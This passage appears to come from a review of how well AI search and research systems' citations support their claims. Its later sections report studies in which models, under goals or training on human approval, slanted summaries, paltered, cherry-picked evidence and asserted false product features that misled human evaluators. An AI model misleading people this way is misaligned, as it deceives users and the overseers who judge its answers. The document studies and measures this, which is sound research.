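If people find support for 33% of the sampled claims, and the judge passes 52% of the sample and 50% of all claims, the estimate with λ = 1 is 31%. In practice, the method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor judge has less influence. In Fiedler's simulations, the method's intervals remained reliable even with weak judges. The method requires new labels for every system, but the work is manageable. Liu and colleagues' annotators took about four minutes per answer, so one person could check 200 answers in about 13 hours.

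## How often cited sources support the claims

Researchers have measured how often cited sources support the claims made by search engines, medical assistants and research agents. The share of fully supported claims ranges from about one in eight to more than nine in ten. The systems differ, but so does what researchers count, and two studies can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### Search engines in 2023

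In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four commercial search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Human raters read the cited pages and found that, on average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers (recall), and 74.5% of the citations helped support their sentence (precision).

YouChat pulls the first average down, with a recall of 11.1% compared with an average of 65% for the other three systems. Recall was also higher on Google queries with a short factual answer (63.4%) than on essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam (44.3%), probably because no web page answers the essay questions directly.

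The paper also reports that precision fell as perceived usefulness rose (r = −0.96), and concludes that answers that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations. This correlation rests on four points, one average for each system, so it can't show that the more helpful answers from any one system have worse citations. The usefulness ratings also ran only from 4.34 to 4.62 on a five-point scale. It is still plausible, as the paper proposes, that staying close to the sources' wording improves precision but can make answers less useful. Bing Chat, which had the highest precision, stayed closest to the wording of its sources. When the researchers asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution that its sources supported but that didn't answer the question.

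Wu and colleagues later audited medical answers with SourceCheckup, an automated check of the sources that seven models cited (*Nature Communications*, 2025). They found that 50% to 90% of responses lacked full support, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). For GPT-4o with web search, the sources failed to support about 30% of individual statements. The rate for whole responses is higher because a response lacks full support if even one of its statements is unsupported. At a 30% failure rate, if failures are independent, only about one in six responses with five statements would be fully supported.

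### Fourteen models and four medical guidelines

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Verifiable by Construction*. They asked 14 models 222 questions about four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o mini had written the questions from 74 subsections of the guidelines, so each question should have an answer in the text. One model selected relevant sections in advance, and all 14 models received the same ones. The researchers told the models to answer in two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quote after each claim.

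Each answer then went through four checks:

1. A model filters out sentences that make no clinical claim.
2. A program checks that the claim has a citation. Each citation counts only for the nearest claim before it.
3. A program runs a verbatim check against the cited section, allowing for ellipses and differences in formatting.
4. A support judge reads the question, the claim and the genuine quotes. It decides whether the quotes support all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradict it.

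The share of claims that pass every check is a strict form of citation recall. The quoted words must contain all the evidence, because the judge is not shown the rest of the guideline. The table gives results for nine of the models, as percentages of all the claims each made. The last two columns come from follow-up tests described below.

| Model | Has a verbatim quote | Quotes give full support | Full support after a search for missing evidence | Quotes give full support, revised instructions |
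|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 | 82.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.5 | 36.4 | 86.0 | 46.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 | 45.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 | 8.3 |

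Three small models had trouble with the citation format. For example, 31% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotes failed the verbatim check, and GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer. The other 11 models attached a genuine quote to at least 90% of their claims, so inaccurate copying was not their main problem.

The main problem was that claims added details missing from their quotes. Claude Opus 5 had genuine quotes for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. In one answer, it recommended telling a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quote covers the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12th week. Such additions account for 347 of the 401 cases in which Opus 5's genuine quotes didn't fully support the claim. In most of the others, the claim overstates how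 strongly the guideline recommends something, for example by changing "should" to "must". Across all 14 models, the judge found only 2 contradictions among 7,049 claims with genuine quotes.

The added details were usually in the guideline. The researchers had a model search the supplied sections for the missing evidence and copy it, and a program confirmed that the copied passage appeared there. This worked for 316 of the 345 Opus 5 claims they tried, which raises its full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. The 85.1% may be somewhat high, because the procedure didn't check again whether the new passage supports the missing detail. Even so, Opus 5 mostly wrote things that its sources support but quoted too little of them. A clinician reading the answer can't tell those details from the ones in the remaining 15% of claims without opening the guideline.

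### How firm is the 37%?

Two of the researchers tested the judge by labelling 70 pairs of claims and quotes without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 91% and 89% of the pairs, and with each other on 91%. In most of the disagreements, the judge was stricter. Both researchers accepted all 30 pairs that it had called fully supported, but they also saw full support in four or five of the 30 that it had called partial. If the judge was equally strict with Opus 5's claims, the true rate of full support would be about 46%. This estimate is rough because the sample was small, and the labellers had helped design the study. Another judge, Grok 4.3, was stricter still, finding full support for 29.6% of the Opus 5 claims that had genuine quotes, compared with 37.8% for the main judge.

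The result also varies between runs. Opus 5 scored 37.1% in the run reported in the paper's abstract, but 43.4% and 43.2% when Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole experiment twice.

The instructions had a larger effect. The original prompt asked for a "SHORT verbatim passage", and a model that follows this instruction will sometimes leave out evidence. The researchers replaced this phrase with a request for a passage that supports every point of the claim. Opus 5's score rose to 54.0% and GPT-5 mini's to 88.6%, and quotes became 27% longer on average. The change is worth making because it takes almost no effort, but GPT-4.1 mini did worse with the new wording, so it is also worth testing on the model in use.

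Opus 5 scored 37.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 76.9%, and claim length accounts for about 7 of the 39 points between them. More than half of Opus 5's claims with genuine quotes had at least 35 words, and long claims contain more details to support. If its claims had been as short as GPT-5.4's, with the same success rate at each length, it would have scored about 45%.

### Reports by research agents

A deep research agent has a harder job because it must find its own sources and combine many of them. Its reports are also much longer. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), the reports from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 averaged roughly 5,000 words.

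*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by running each one in the same kind of research agent. A program extracted the citations from the finished reports and downloaded the pages. The researchers then scored each pair of a sentence and a cited page on whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the facts. They used models for the last two judgements.

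For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. The share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The links therefore usually led to relevant pages, but those pages often lacked the stated fact. Three open models produced a properly cited report for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

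The support scores depend heavily on how the program assigns citations to sentences. When a citation appears at the end of a passage, the program also applies it to every earlier sentence in the passage without its own citation. If a four-sentence passage has one citation, at the end, and the cited page supports only the last two sentences, this study records two successes and two failures. The guideline study would count the citation as fully supporting the last sentence and the first three sentences as uncited. The broader rule can therefore count a source as failing to support sentences that the citation was never meant to cover.

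The study also scores each cited page separately, so unlike Liu and colleagues, it gives no credit to pages that support a sentence only when taken together.

The paper gives no limit on how much of each page the model that judged support could read. The model that judged relevance received only the first 5,000 characters, about 800 words. If the same limit applied to the support judge, a fact further down a long page would have counted as missing. The researchers adjusted the support judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people.

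The number of questions is also unclear. The paper describes a set of 130, but it gives success rates such as 96.7%, 93.3% and 83.3%. These match 29, 28 and 25 reports out of 30, and none of them matches a whole number of reports out of 130. Each model probably answered 30 questions, so small differences between models mean little.

Other audits also report wide ranges. According to *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors*, DeepTRACE found that sources failed to support between a quarter and nearly half of the claims in search answers, and 97.5% of the claims in one research agent's reports.

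### The effect of more searching

Onweller and colleagues tested whether an agent that searches more supports its claims better. They limited how many tool calls (uses of a tool such as web search) two models could make. The table shows the percentage of sentence-and-page pairs in which the page supported the sentence.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
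| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

Support fell for both models, although at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic at every depth. The paper's abstract reports an average drop of about 42%, but this is a drop of 42 percentage points, the average of 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6. Relative to its initial rate, support fell by 79% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for Opus 4.6.

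The direction of this result is more credible than its size. The paper doesn't report how many citations each percentage is based on, and an agent with two tool calls can't cite much, so 78.6% could be 11 out of 14 and 80.0% could be 4 out of 5. GPT-5.4's final score also looks out of line. In the main test, where the commercial models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, which is higher than any of its results in the table beyond two calls.

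Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model mixes up facts more often as sources accumulate. The scoring rule could also contribute. If more searching leads to longer passages with one citation at the end, the program will assign more sentences to each citation, and more of them will fail. Counting the sentences per citation at each depth would help separate the two explanations.

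### Where agents lose the source

Independent evidence indicates that combining sources is the difficult part. Many research systems divide the work among several models. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three leading open-source systems of this kind, comparing each component's output with the text it had received. The comparison used 20 research questions and up to about 200 sentences per component.

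Components that condensed one document at a time did well, with mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of their output, depending on the system. The searcher in Nvidia's AI-Q also summarizes all the documents found for a query together, with an error rate of 62.0%. The researcher component made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences.

"Mistakes" here include both false statements and citation failures. A component makes a citation mistake if it uses information that arrived without a citation, leaves out a citation, or passes on only some of the citations it needs. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. About 31% of these were statements that its input didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes. So in well over half of all the final errors, the orchestrator's input contained the information, but the orchestrator mishandled the citation. Opus 5 had a similar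 problem with the medical guidelines, where the evidence was usually available but missing from the quote.

Hirsch and colleagues tried two simple fixes. They told the orchestrator to avoid uncited information, and they gave it the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes. These changes raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7, without making the reports worse. The modest gains suggest that most errors have other causes. The measurements are approximate, since the automatic judge's error labels matched people's for 76% of 50 sentences.

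### Invented and misnamed sources

Topaz and colleagues found that models without web access still often invent sources, and web search did not immediately solve the problem. In early 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. The researchers chose excerpts that led straight to the article in an ordinary Google search. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37% wrong, and Grok 3 got 94% wrong. Of Grok 3's 200 replies, 154 cited links that led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its replies.

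By 2026, research agents rarely cited dead links. Onweller and colleagues quote another study's estimate that 11% to 57% of citations from commercial models are invented, but in their own test at least 94% of the commercial models' links worked. This is probably because an agent can copy an address from its search results instead of recalling one. Some of the links that failed pointed to real pages that had moved or that blocked automated visitors.

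The Tow Center measured only whether tools could name a source, not whether the source supported a claim.

### Chatbots and the day's news

For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions over 14 days in February 2026. The questions were based on same-day BBC articles in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, and four of the six scored above 90%. Accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower on average when the researchers later asked one day's questions again without answer options.

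How often a chatbot gave links was a poor predictor of its accuracy. GPT-5 gave a link in 97.8% of its replies and answered 85.0% of questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro gave links least often, in 84.7% of replies, but answered 93.7% of questions correctly. The study covered only six chatbots, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

Most errors came from the search. In 71.5% of the 1,497 wrong answers, the chatbot had found nothing suitable or a different source with different details. In only 3.3%, it had found the right source and misread it. This fits the results for research agents, which also made few mistakes when they worked from one document. One BBC article in Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbot answered from English reports that gave 10% to 12%. That answer would pass a support check because the English reports contain the figure.

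### Models from autumn 2026

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) asked six systems, including newer ones such as OpenAI's Astra, whether earlier papers had studied a given research question. In one test, the researchers supplied the papers, so the systems didn't have to search. Independent checks rejected 26 of the systems' 38 claims that a paper was a near match for the question. That is 68%, although the uncertainty interval runs from 38% to 100% because there were so few claims.

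These papers were real and the systems had access to them, but the systems overstated how much the papers covered. The overall conclusions were often more careful than the citations. In another part of the study, 58% to 90% of such errors, depending on the system, appeared in answers that acknowledged the question was still open, so someone who checked only the conclusion would have missed them.

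The systems also caught most of these errors when they checked the 38 claims themselves, rejecting 21 of the 26 wrong ones and keeping 9 of the 12 correct ones. Checking citations a second time therefore looks worthwhile even when the same model does it, though it would also remove some good citations.

### What each figure counts

Three models appear in both the guideline study and the research-agent study, and the two studies rank them in opposite orders.

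| Model | Claims fully supported by quotes (Zhang and colleagues) | Sentence-and-page pairs with support (Onweller and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 47.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.9% | 68.9% |

Haiku does badly in the first study largely because it leaves claims uncited and alters quotes. The second study doesn't require quotes and scores only sentences its program can assign a citation to. GPT-5 mini picks good quotes from a few supplied sections, but this doesn't help it much when it has to find and combine web pages. A builder choosing a model should therefore look for a test that resembles how the model will be used.

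Studies also differ in how they treat sources whose text is unavailable. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus*, 37% of the real papers that the research agents cited were closed or behind a paywall. Onweller and colleagues give a citation zero for support if the page contradicts the claim, doesn't mention it or leaves the judge uncertain. *CompareDR* (2026), a newer benchmark for research reports, has its judge record insufficient material separately from contradiction. Without this separation, a support rate of 50% doesn't show how many of the other claims conflict with their sources.

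| Study | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 51.5% | Sentences that the cited pages fully support |
| Liu and colleagues | 74.5% | Citations that help support their sentence |
| SourceCheckup | 10–50% | Medical responses in which the sources support every statement |
| SourceCheckup | about 70% | Statements by GPT-4o with web search that the sources support |
| Zhang and colleagues | 13–78% | Claims that the attached verbatim quotes fully support |
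| Zhang and colleagues | 29–93% | The same, plus claims whose missing evidence a model found in the supplied sections |
| Onweller and colleagues | 39–77% | Pairs of a sentence and one cited page in which the page supports the sentence (commercial models) |
| *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* | 12 of 38 | Claims of a near match between a supplied paper and a research question that survived checking |
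| Suzgun and colleagues | 69–96% | Multiple-choice news questions answered correctly, whatever the citation |
| Columbia Journalism Review | over 60% | Requests to identify a news article that the tools answered incorrectly |
| Topaz and colleagues | 35.3% | Replies without web search that named an untraceable paper (2026 models) |

Comparisons within one row are the safest, because the systems usually answered the same questions and had the same judge. Across studies, the most comparable figures are the 51.5% of sentences from 2023 and the roughly 70% of GPT-4o's statements, because both are shares of single statements checked against the cited sources. The nearest figure for a recent model is Claude Opus 5's 85.1%, which also counts evidence outside the quote. But these three numbers don't measure progress, because the 2023 systems had to search the web to answer all kinds of questions,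 while Opus 5 received guideline sections that usually contained the answer.

The 39% to 77% range for research agents is more comparable to the 74.5% precision than to any of the recall figures, but it doesn't count cases where several pages support a sentence only when taken together. The last three rows measure accuracy or the naming of sources, so they can't be compared with support rates. Testing whether citations have improved since 2023 would require asking current systems the old questions and scoring the answers by the old rules.

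## Why a fully supported answer can be false or one-sided

A system with 100% citation recall and 100% citation precision could still give false answers, because a source can be wrong, meant as a joke, or about a fictional world. Its answers could also mislead readers about the evidence even if every sentence were true.

### Supported but false

OpenAI and DeepMind both tested their quoting systems on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. An answer counts as truthful if it is literally true of the real world, and as informative if it reduces the uncertainty the question raises, so "I have no comment" is truthful but uninformative.

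Menick and colleagues had raters judge the same GopherCite answers in two ways. In one, they saw each answer with its quote and judged whether it was plausible and supported, as in DeepMind's other tests. In the other, they saw the answer without its quote, next to the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers.

| System | Supported and plausible | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
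|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, no sources | – | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite, best of 16 | 59.3% | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |

On questions designed to mislead, raters accepted 59.3% of GopherCite's answers as supported and plausible, but only 22.4% were truthful. At least 36.9% of all answers were therefore supported but untrue, which is more than six in ten of the supported ones. Searching the web and quoting from it raised the combined score by only one point, and the share of truthful answers fell, apparently because Gopher sometimes gave an empty reply while GopherCite nearly always gave a definite answer. The failure rate on ordinary questions should be much lower.

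The answer that Red Bull gives you "wings" came from this test. Another question was what firemen do to houses containing controversial books. GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*, in which the fireman Guy Montag burns outlawed books and the houses where people hide them. The page describes the novel correctly, but the answer doesn't mention that the burning happens in a novel. Raters marked both answers as plausible and supported, although their comments suggest they knew the claims weren't literally true.

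Clearer instructions to raters might fix some of this. But Menick and colleagues point to the deeper problem that a system required to quote a source can say only what someone has written down. To answer truthfully that Red Bull doesn't give you wings, GopherCite would need a page that says so. Hardly anyone would bother to write one, while the slogan is easy to find. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it", because articles debunk the 10% myth. A quote requirement can therefore help with famous misconceptions but do harm where the truth is too obvious to publish. Menick and colleagues suggest letting the model argue from common sense as well as quote sources.

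WebGPT did better, with 75% of its answers truthful and 54% both truthful and informative, according to Nakano and colleagues. It beat GPT-3, the model it was built from, on both measures. With one prompt, GPT-3 avoided falsehoods by replying "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, while WebGPT almost always tried to answer.

Nakano and colleagues think WebGPT repeated fewer misconceptions because Bing filters out some bad pages and because their instructions favoured reliable sources. OpenAI's raters scored the trustworthiness of the references, whereas DeepMind's raters didn't see a web address. This may explain part of the gap between WebGPT's 54% and GopherCite's 22%, but the two companies also used different models and rating procedures.

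WebGPT still quoted some very unreliable pages. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and wish for it, it replied that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues suspect that it was poorly prepared for such questions because most of its training questions were ordinary ones from Reddit.

A list of approved sources would keep out pages like that one. However, as Menick and colleagues point out, even Wikipedia contains errors, and no list would cover every topic people ask about.

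### Sources written by language models

Today's systems can also cite web pages that other models wrote. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The four services cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers extracted the text of 19,154 of them and ran it through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classified about 16% as AI-generated. The pages it classified this way made up 27.8% of all the pages Copilot cited, compared with 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

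Allaham and Diakopoulos call their estimate a lower bound because Pangram misses some AI-generated text. In their tests, it correctly classified all 200 human-written samples but missed 31.4% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. If it missed the same share of the cited pages, the true figure would be about 23%. But the bound applies only to pages whose text the researchers could extract. If none of the remaining pages, which included PDFs and images, were AI-generated, the share among all cited pages would be just under 12%.

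An AI-generated page can be accurate, and the audit did not check whether these pages were. But if one model invents a fact and a website publishes it, a second model can cite the website, and its answer will pass every check of support. Finding another page that agrees may not help much, since the same model could have written both.

### Misleading with true statements

An answer can also mislead when all of its sources are right. Psychologists who study deception between people call one form of this paltering. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines it as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". It differs from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, which means passively withholding relevant information.

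In the Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014), Rogers says that people who palter, or mislead with true statements, do so knowingly. It is hard to establish what a language model intends, but its answer can mislead a reader whether or not it intends to. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), which classifies deceptive behaviour in models, has a category called "pragmatic distortion" that includes citing real sources selectively and using accurate quotes out of context.

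Take a health insurance plan that charges a fixed fee for primary care, caps a family's yearly costs at $8,900 and covers no doctors outside its network except in emergencies. A summary can make this plan look better than it is without stating anything false:

- It can leave out the restriction on doctors.
- It can spend three sentences on the fixed fee and half a sentence on the restriction.
- It can put the fixed fee first and the restriction last.
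- It can mention "a yearly cap on costs" without giving the amount.
- It can describe the cap as "just $8,900".
- It can quote the plan's own advertising as if an independent reviewer had written it.

In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested whether models do such things when given a reason to. They wrote 160 scenarios in which someone has to make a decision, each with three facts in favour of a choice and three against. A model summarized the same six facts twice, first with neutral instructions and then with a role and a goal, such as that of an enrolment specialist whose employer wants more families to join an insurance plan. The instructions never told the model to mislead anyone.

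The insurance example is based on one of these scenarios. With neutral instructions, one model listed the $8,900 cap and warned that costs could be unpredictable. With the sales goal, it wrote "just $8,900" and called the emergency exception a "safety net". Both summaries mentioned all six facts. The second also claimed that the restriction keeps premiums low, which none of the facts supported.

This pattern was typical of the 12 model configurations tested. Giving the models a goal changed the order and wording of the facts more than it changed which facts they included. With a goal, they still included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones, compared with 99.3% and 99.6% under neutral instructions.

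To measure order, the researchers took every pair of one favourable and one unfavourable fact. They scored it 1 if the favourable fact came first, 0.5 if both first appeared in the same sentence, and 0 otherwise. Having a goal raised the average by 0.106. To measure wording, a model judge scored each mention of a fact from −1 (hurts the goal) to 1 (helps it), and the average rose by 0.202. For emphasis, they calculated

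(*T*⁺ − *T*⁻) / (*T*⁺ + *T*⁻),

where *T*⁺ and *T*⁻ are the amounts of text devoted to favourable and unfavourable facts. This shifted significantly in 7 of the 12 configurations.

Larger models and those that reasoned before answering were not consistently more neutral. Distortion was strongest in scenarios about media, workplaces and finance, and close to zero for most models in legal scenarios.

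To test whether people notice the difference, the study had two annotators compare 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair had been written with a goal. The annotators picked the goal-driven summary as giving a better impression than the facts warranted in 56% of their judgements on the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, and in 14% on the 25 pairs with the lowest. The figure for a typical pair is probably in between, since these pairs were the extremes.

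The experiment shows that a summary can mislead even when a check of its facts finds almost nothing missing. Because the experiment used invented facts and gave models an explicit interest in the outcome, it does not show how often an ordinary search assistant slants its answers.

### What sentence scores ignore

Rearranging an answer's sentences doesn't change its citation recall or precision, so these scores can't detect a misleading order. They can sometimes detect misleading wording, because misleading wording fails the "according to" test. A strict judge might therefore fail "just $8,900".

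The most serious gap in citation checks is that they don't detect omissions. If an answer has *n* claims and its sources support all of them, recall is *n*/*n*, or 100%. Deleting any claim makes recall (*n* − 1)/(*n* − 1), which is still 100%. Precision also stays at 100%, because the deleted claim's citations are removed with it.

When an answer's recall is below 100%, deleting a supported claim lowers it slightly, for example from 9/10 (90%) to 8/9 (88.9%). The penalty doesn't depend on what the claim said, so deleting a claim about a fatal side effect lowers recall as much as deleting the year a study came out.

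Adding a caveat to an answer with perfect recall can only lower its score. If the answer has *n* claims before the caveat is added, and the judge accepts the caveat with probability *q*, the expected recall becomes (*n* + *q*)/(*n* + 1). With four original claims and a 90% chance of acceptance, the expected recall is 98%. A system that tries to maximize recall therefore has a small incentive to leave the caveat out.

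### Ten trials of a drug

Suppose researchers have run ten trials of a drug, all of equal size and quality. Three show a benefit and seven do not. One answer describes only the three positive trials, with a sentence and a citation for each. Another answer describes all ten in the same way and adds an eleventh sentence without a citation: "Overall, most trials found no benefit."

The first answer gets a perfect score. The second has a recall of 10/11, or 91%, because its overall judgement, the sentence that the reader needs most, has no source.

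The obvious remedy is to cite all ten trials for that sentence. The table shows how those citations score under the rules of Liu and colleagues, which give credit to sources that together support a claim even if none does so alone.

| Answer | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Three positive trials only | 3/3 = 100% | 3/3 = 100% |
| All ten trials, judgement uncited | 10/11 = 91% | 10/10 = 100% |
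| All ten trials, judgement cites all ten, judge accepts it | 11/11 = 100% | 20/20 = 100% |
| All ten trials, judgement cites all ten, judge rejects it | 10/11 = 91% | 10/20 = 50% |

If the judge reads all ten sources and counts correctly, the fair answer also gets 100%. But a judge might reject the sentence because it appears in no single source, or lose track of ten documents at once. The ten extra citations then get no credit, and precision falls to 50%. The system would then have scored better by leaving the judgement uncited.

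The result also depends on the exact wording. ALCE gives no credit for a partly supporting citation that the others make unnecessary. Any nine of the ten trials are enough to show that most found no benefit, so ALCE counts all ten citations as irrelevant. Precision is therefore 50%, even though recall is 100%. If the sentence instead says that "seven of the ten trials found no benefit", all ten citations are needed to support it, and precision returns to 100%.

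A scorer could also exempt the judgement from needing a source because it follows from earlier sentences, as Xu and colleagues do for reasoning. The fair answer then scores 10/10, but under all of these rules it can at best tie with the one-sided answer. The one-sided answer could also add "Overall, the trials show a benefit" and cite its three trials. A judge who sees only those three might well accept this, for a recall of 4/4. The other seven trials don't affect the score because the answer doesn't cite them.

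### The incentive to cherry-pick

A score that ignores omissions does more damage when developers train a model on it. WebGPT's raters, for example, judged answers by their references and did not have to research the questions themselves. A rater who sees only the three positive trials therefore has no particular reason to mark the answer down, and a reward model trained on such ratings won't learn to penalize leaving out the other seven.

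Nakano and colleagues acknowledged in their 2021 paper that a model does best by cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and with harder or more subjective questions.

Convincing references are easy to find for most positions. If 30% of the pages about a question favour one side, ten pages chosen at random will include at least one that does 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If only 10% favour it, the chance is still 65%.

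The paper also reports "early signs" of cherry-picking, but the evidence is thin. Nakano and colleagues had noticed that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions built into a question. To examine this, they wrote three questions about each of ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions. For the moon landing, the sceptical question was whether it could be fake, the neutral one was when it happened, and the affirming one was why the government faked it. They put all 60 questions to three sizes of WebGPT and checked the answers.

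Questions that affirmed a false belief seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often than the other two kinds. But each model answered only 20 questions of each kind, so a measured rate of 50% could be off by about 22 points either way, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion. The models refuted the false beliefs more often than they affirmed them, and the phrasing of the question had no clear effect on this.

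A model can also accept a question's assumption without cherry-picking. A search for why the government faked the moon landing may return mostly pages based on the same assumption. The model could then repeat claims from these pages without having passed over any contrary evidence.

The same paper has a clearer example of one-sidedness, on a question that isn't disputed. The researchers asked WebGPT 64 times what a wedding looks like. Twenty answers mentioned America or Americans, and only four focused on another named culture. Eight noted that there is no standard wedding, but seven of these still included details typical of a Western one, even though each detail could have had an accurate source.

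### Claims that are hard to quote

In 2022, Menick and colleagues also warned about cherry-picking, such as citing a study without mentioning that several other studies failed to replicate it. An answer can also cherry-pick on a contentious claim, by presenting one view as the truth when society has reached no consensus or by presenting the majority's opinion as fact.

Other claims are hard to support with any short quote. Menick and colleagues mention negative claims, like the one about US presidents and AI research, and statistical claims, such as that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam". The information may be available, but no page states the conclusion.

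Many fair summaries of evidence are statistical claims, such as "Seven of the ten trials found no benefit", or negative ones, such as "nobody has tested the drug in children". GopherCite has nothing to quote for these unless a published review already contains such a sentence, but a single positive trial usually has a quotable sentence in its abstract. A system that must back each claim with one quote will therefore tend to report individual findings and leave out statements about the evidence as a whole. This can make its answers one-sided even if nobody rewards it for taking sides.

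Most of these warnings are predictions based on how the systems work. DeepMind did observe that GopherCite gave false answers with supporting quotes and sometimes chose misleading evidence, even from authoritative sources. The paper does not report how often the evidence was misleading. Neither company showed that training had made its model cherry-pick more.

### Later tests of the prediction

Two later studies tested a broader version of the prediction, that training on human approval makes a model better at misleading people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used a small Llama 2 model that answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its answers. They trained it with reinforcement learning, once with each of two reward models built from human judgements. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide whether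 an answer was right, and could consult the passage as they did so.

Training made the evaluators approve more answers, by 9.4 percentage points with one reward model and 6.0 with the other, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators' acceptance of the wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one experiment and from 46.7% to 70.2% in the other. When training rewarded actual correctness instead, evaluators accepted the model's wrong answers far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

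The evidence on cherry-picking is weaker. Wen and colleagues report that the models defended wrong answers with selected fragments of the passage, and that even evaluators who checked had difficulty catching this. They give examples but no counts, so it is unclear whether training made the behaviour more common. The models also invented evidence before and after training, and in one case a trained model presented made-up statistics as quotes. A verbatim check would have caught the invented quotes but not the selected fragments.

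Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured paltering, which they define as using partial truths to mislead or to obscure essential truths. For example, an adviser might mention a fund's strong past returns but not its high risk. They compared small Llama models before and after training that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction. In a simulated shop, paltering rose by 57.8%, apparently meaning percentage points. On two broader sets of questions, it rose by only 7.9% and 4.1%.

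Paltering also did more damage after training. The researchers scored how well the purchases suited the users, and estimated that paltering lowered this score by 0.49 before training and 0.89 after.

The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size, because a model did the counting and people barely agreed on what to count. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was between 0.03 and 0.18 for the categories in the study. The model's labels matched those of the majority of people in 70% to 90% of cases.

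Training in the shop also increased outright falsehoods. When one assistant knew that the cheapest product lacked a feature the user wanted, it claimed the product had the feature 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. A support check against the product data would catch these claims but pass many of the misleading truths. Adding such a check to training might therefore reduce the false claims but leave the misleading truths, or even encourage them, though Liang and colleagues did not test this.

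The model did not choose among competing web sources in either study, so the original prediction about references still needs a direct test. Researchers could train two copies of a model, showing raters only the references chosen by the first copy, but both the references and the remaining search results for the second. If Nakano and colleagues are right, the first copy should learn to leave out more of the contrary evidence.

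## Checking a whole answer for one-sidedness

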